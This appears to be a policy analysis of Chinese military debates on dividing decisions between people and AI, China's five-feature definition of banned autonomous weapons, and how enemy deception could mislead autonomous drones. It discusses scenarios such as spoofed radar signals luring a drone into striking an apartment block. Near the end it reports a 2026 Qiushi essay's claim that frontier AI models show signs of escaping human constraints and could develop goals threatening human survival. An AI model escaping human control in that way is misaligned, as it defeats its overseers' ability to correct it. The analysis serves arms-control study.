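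Zhang, Wang and Liu expect countermeasures to multiply and conclude that drones' algorithms will have to keep improving. They also recommend combining several kinds of sensor, so that an enemy would have to make false camera images, inertial readings and perhaps satellite signals agree with one another. This helps a good deal with navigation but less with identifying targets, because an inertial sensor can't detect whether a lorry is real. Yuan, Ye and Qin propose that drones share new lessons within minutes. Any trick would then stop working sooner, but the sharing depends on the links that the enemy is trying to cut. Wang and Yan's swarm, in which no drone is indispensable, survives the loss of individual drones but not a flaw common to all of them.

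Another response is for people to make the decision before the enemy can interfere. Writing about precision strikes on especially important targets, a contributor to *PLA Daily* (2021) insisted that people must decide whether, when and how to strike. After that, the contributor wrote, AI could run the operation, and each weapon could complete its own OODA loop with support from the wider network. The link then matters much less, because the strike is approved before the weapon enters the jamming. But the approval can go out of date. If an officer approves an attack on a headquarters at 9:00 and the staff moves out at 9:20, a weapon that arrives at 9:30 without a link has to determine for itself whether the approval still holds.

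## Official policy and the division of decisions between people and machines

Most Chinese military writers divide decisions between people and machines. People set the aims of the war, the limits on violence and the plan of the campaign, while machines sense, calculate and, closest to the enemy, act. In 2018 Li Fenglei and co-authors at China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state missile maker, wrote that people will withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns, while machines will move to the front and do most of the tactical work. Iida, who summarises their article in the Japanese survey of PLA debates, found that the mainstream view was of people and AI commanding together, each making up for the other's weaknesses.

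A contributor to PLA Daily (2019) held both positions, arguing that intelligent weapons do not reduce the part people play in war but move some human functions into the weapon. Engineers and officers do decide beforehand what the weapon will treat as a target, but their judgement is then fixed and can't allow for a trick the enemy invents later. The same article called for close attention to AI's potential weak points and loopholes.

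Zhang and Meng's formula of November 2026 has people judge quality and machines judge quantity, which divides the work by kind rather than by rank. In their article, a commander gives a first intuition to the system, which may recommend the opposite or propose a plan that the commander had never considered. The division is therefore not entirely clean, since proposing a new plan is hardly quantitative work. Zhang and Meng also want soldiers, drones, reconnaissance platforms and command posts to observe and judge for themselves without waiting for orders, so that the others can keep a basic cycle of perception going if the enemy knocks out a headquarters. They do not say whether a drone may also fire in that situation.

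### Decisions at three levels

Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun of the Academy of Military Science give the most precise division in a *PLA Daily* article of 18 April 2019, which Iida summarises. They distinguish tactics (single fights) from campaigns (series of operations that make up a larger effort) and from strategy.

| Level | What machines may decide | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
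| Tactical | Which targets to attack and whether to attack them, above all in air, missile and network defence | Operations that are politically sensitive, have special objectives or take place in a complex environment |
| Campaign | Part of the planning, the assignment of tasks, the selection of targets and the allocation of resources | The rest of these decisions |
| Strategic | Nothing, since AI only assists | Personnel, when to start and end a war, and weapons that can cause mass casualties |

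Yuan Yun and colleagues cite speed as the reason to give AI authority over tactical decisions, and wrote in 2019 that this transfer was already accelerating. At the strategic level, they want people to keep the final decision even if the technology improves rapidly.

Other authors divide the decisions differently. Wang Ronghui of the PLA's armoured forces academy would keep people at the core of the whole OODA loop, arguing that machines cannot surpass human creativity or adaptability. Li Minghai of the National Defense University would for now leave people the high-level decisions that require a certain artistry, but expects AI to make strategic decisions with no human involvement if neural networks advance far enough.

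In CNA's 52 articles from 2017 to 2020, Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that most authors kept people in command, while a minority expected machines to replace them. In light of Li's forecast, some of this disagreement may be about timing. An author who expects people to be in charge in 2030 and one who expects machines to have replaced them by 2050 could hold the same view of the technology.

Iida concluded in 2020 that the PLA had reached no consensus on dividing decisions between people and machines, and that authors did not share a term for decisions made jointly. Support for leaving high-level decisions to people was fairly strong, but some authors wanted AI to make higher-level decisions as it improved. Iida also cites the Japanese scholar Asano Ryo, who found that theorists were keen on intelligentized warfare but practitioners were not. This finding is relevant to the tactical row of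 the table because practitioners would have to work near the launchers.

An American forecast follows roughly the same order. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Stokes (2024) expected the PLA to use AI first to disrupt an opponent's command, including its AI. The PLA would then use AI to control swarms, allocate scarce munitions and draft tactical and operational plans. Stokes expected China to hesitate longest to use AI for strategic and political decisions, because the technology was immature and China's leaders insist on tight political control, particularly of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and US President Joe Biden agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

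### Where a deceived machine could kill unnoticed

Yuan Yun and colleagues give machines the most authority at the tactical level, where a deceived machine could most easily kill without anyone noticing. Suppose an army sends out drones to find and destroy radars without human approval for each attack. An enemy puts a transmitter that imitates a radar on the roof of an apartment building. A drone detects the signal, classifies the building as a radar site and destroys it. No officer has looked at the target, and if the drone had no radio link, no officer knows about the attack.

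People might learn of the mistake afterwards, but only from a source other than the drones. Lan Shunzheng, a researcher at a Chinese think tank whom Iida also cites, expects a swarm of different drones to handle reconnaissance, electronic warfare, attack and the assessment of results. If the drone that checks the ruins runs the same AI model as the one that attacked, it may well repeat the error and report a destroyed radar. An air-defence crew is more likely to discover its mistake, because it sees its own missiles launch and will soon hear if an airliner is missing.

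The exceptions that Yuan Yun and colleagues allow offer less protection than they seem to. A person must take over when an operation is politically sensitive or its environment is complex, but somebody has to recognise such a case before the machine fires. Deception works by making a sensitive case look ordinary, so the drone classifies the building with the transmitter as a simple target.

Limits that people set beforehand protect better because they do not depend on recognising anything. If an officer confines the drones to a valley with no houses and to half an hour of searching, a false radar in a city cannot lure them there unless the enemy also deceives them about their own position, for example with false satellite signals.

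At the campaign level, a person usually knows about the killing but may not know that it is a mistake. For example, planning software might take a false headquarters for a real one and put it on a list of 200 targets, which an officer then approves. The staff has more time to find the error than a missile-defence crew would, but if nobody finds it, every unit that receives the plan will act on the error. Deception at the strategic level could do the most harm, for instance by persuading leaders that an attack on China has begun. It can't kill anyone until those leaders act, so several people have a chance to doubt it first.

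Zhang and Meng's ideas about campaign decisions would make this kind of deception more useful to an enemy. They want commanders to accept a satisfactory plan in the time available instead of looking for the best one. They also want commanders to place forces according to the probability of each enemy action, which the software keeps recalculating. An enemy who can't hide an attack might still draw troops away from it by raising the estimated probability of a different one. Zhang and Meng also want the system to adjust its models during the war, correcting its conclusions whenever new facts refute them. That would help it recover from a deception if the new facts are true, but it could be deceived again if the enemy supplies them.

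Yuan Yun and colleagues do not list deception among their exceptions, at least in Iida's summary, but Iida also reports warnings in *PLA Daily* that enemy deception could mislead AI. One of the three articles Iida cites for this, by Zeng Zilin and Zou Li, appeared on 25 April 2019, a week after the newspaper published the three-level scheme. Iida mentions no author who revised the division of decisions between people and machines to account for this danger.

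### The five features of a banned weapon

China has stated its official position mainly in papers for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's member states have a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons.

On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation told this group that it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but stressed that the ban would cover only their use. When asked by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, the delegation said it did not support banning development or production, so an army could still build and store the weapons. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), from an American think tank, notes that the Chinese air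 force announced details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day. China's offer to negotiate was also fairly safe to make, because at that meeting France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all rejected negotiating any new law on these weapons.

China's 2018 paper defined a lethal autonomous weapon by five features, which Lawfare, an American legal website, quotes. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats them almost word for word, but now as the marks of an "unacceptable" weapon:

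1. Lethality: it carries a sufficient lethal payload and the means to use it.
2. Autonomy: no person intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution: it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities further than people expected.

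China proposes that states consider banning weapons that have all five features, as the treaty's protocol on blinding lasers did for those weapons. It says the list is not complete, so a weapon might have to meet more conditions before a ban applied. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* also reads the features as cumulative, so that a weapon lacking just one of them is allowed to be autonomous as long as it has "appropriate" human involvement.

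The 2022 paper repeats the earlier definition and also describes "acceptable" weapons. These may be highly autonomous, but must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The weapons must also comply with the laws of war on distinguishing civilians from combatants, proportionate force and precaution. The next table applies these rules to four imaginary systems.

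| System | Features it lacks | Result under the 2022 wording |
|---|---|---|
| A swarm that keeps learning, attacks everyone in an area and ignores recall | None | Unacceptable |
| A drone with no radio link that hunts tanks, using a model that no longer learns | Indiscriminate killing, evolution | Not banned, but nobody can suspend it |
| A ship's automatic defence gun with an off switch | At least impossibility of termination | Acceptable if it obeys the laws of war |
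| An unarmed reconnaissance drone that does everything by itself | At least lethality | No humanitarian concern, in China's view |

The tank-hunting drone falls between the two categories. Jamming gives an army more reason to build this drone than any other weapon. China describes the main purpose of autonomy as reducing "the dependence on human and external resources" and helping a weapon survive on the battlefield. This is close to the argument for autonomy as a response to jamming, though the paper never mentions jamming. But the rule that a person must be able to suspend a drone at any time requires a working link to it. Taken literally, the rule would forbid sending an armed drone to choose targets where the enemy can cut the link. A state could try to meet the rule with a timer or a boundary that makes the drone stop by itself, but these limits are set in advance and don't let anyone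 stop the drone if they change their mind after launch.

The proposed ban also would not cover a drone that attacks only what it classifies as a tank, even if the enemy has tricked it into classifying buses as tanks. Such a drone does not kill regardless of target, so it lacks the fourth feature required for a ban. The rules for acceptable weapons would still require its users to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but each country would decide for itself how to ensure that.

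China's diplomats do not consider the five-feature definition too restrictive. *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes an article in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics* that reports interviews with some of them. They thought technology could soon produce weapons with no human oversight at all, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. That is a fair answer to the claim that fully autonomous weapons are science fiction, but it doesn't explain why a weapon that nobody controls should also have to learn and kill indiscriminately before states ban it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes a simpler test that seven European countries proposed in 2022. They would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest.

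### The reasons China gives

The 2022 paper gives humanitarian, legal and ethical reasons for human control, and also cites the need to prevent unintended escalation. It does not mention hacking, spoofing or data poisoning. It comes closest when it asks countries to take account of "the confrontation on the modern battlefields" when they reduce the risks of acceptable weapons. "Confrontation" could include deception, and the demand that weapons be "secure" could include protection against hackers, but the text does not directly support either reading. The five features, which the 2018 paper also relied on, do not refer to enemy interference either.

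The same paper fits the division of decisions well in one respect, because it leaves China free to automate the sensing and calculating that its military writers want to give to machines. It breaks the "killing chain" into the four steps of the OODA loop, and argues that autonomy in some of them need not make a weapon indiscriminate and that general restrictions might weaken legitimate defence. It also asks states to treat defensive weapons separately from offensive ones, and weapons against equipment separately from weapons against people. Automatic missile defence, the clearest case in Yuan Yun and colleagues' tactical row, would fall into the more favourable category both times, as a defensive weapon and as one used against equipment.

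The Chinese foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) covers all military AI. It opens with concerns about strategic security and rules on governance and ethics, but not about enemy interference with AI. AGORA, a database of AI policies, has an entry under the same title (2021), and its machine-generated summary lists human oversight, compliance with international law and the prevention of arms races among the paper's aims. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) states its conclusion in the title, though a position paper addressed to other governments could hardly have prevented China from building them.

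Later statements are no more specific. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has advocated a "people-centered approach in military applications of AI". In its *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the same weapons convention that November, China repeats the principle and asks that military AI serve peace, comply with humanitarian law and minimize collateral casualties. It supports further talks on autonomous weapons, but does not restate the five features, call for a ban or name any system that people must control. The paper does not mention hacking, spoofing or poisoning.

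China has been cautious at the international summits on military AI. It endorsed the general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed blueprint at Seoul in 2024 or the declaration at A Coruña in February 2026. The United States did not sign the A Coruña declaration either. China supports the principle of human control at the UN, so declining to sign does not show that it rejects the principle, but it has made fewer written commitments about how that control should work as a result.

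None of these diplomatic texts specifies which decisions a PLA commander should leave to a machine. Stokes called China's policy on autonomous weapons ambiguous and thought it left open the possibility that China would field them once the technology matured. In early 2024 Stokes saw no PLA weapon with a meaningful degree of AI-enabled autonomy, but that judgement is now nearly three years old.

### The *Qiushi* essay

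Qing Yuan's November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), goes further than the diplomatic papers in describing AI itself as a danger. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), a rapid growth in AI's abilities, they might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website republished the passage on 27 November in an extract titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"

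The essay addresses the military mainly in the sentence before that warning. Qing Yuan writes that armies are deploying autonomous uncrewed platforms faster, that intelligent command systems are shortening the time for decisions, and that an algorithm's misjudgement could easily escalate a conflict. The essay adds that international law is poorly suited to restraining autonomous weapons and does not settle who is guilty of a war crime. These are reasons to slow the tactical decisions that Yuan Yun and colleagues wanted to hand over to machines. But Qing Yuan does not mention an enemy causing the misjudgement. The hacking described in the essay is by criminals who used AI to attack cities' water and electricity systems in 2026.

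Qing Yuan asks that AI always remain under human control, but names no weapon that this would rule out and gives no instructions to the PLA. Because great powers distrust one another, the essay advises governments to start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, while holding long-term talks on autonomous weapons. It blames part of the distrust on unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, and lists the control of military AI among the areas where cooperation has suffered.
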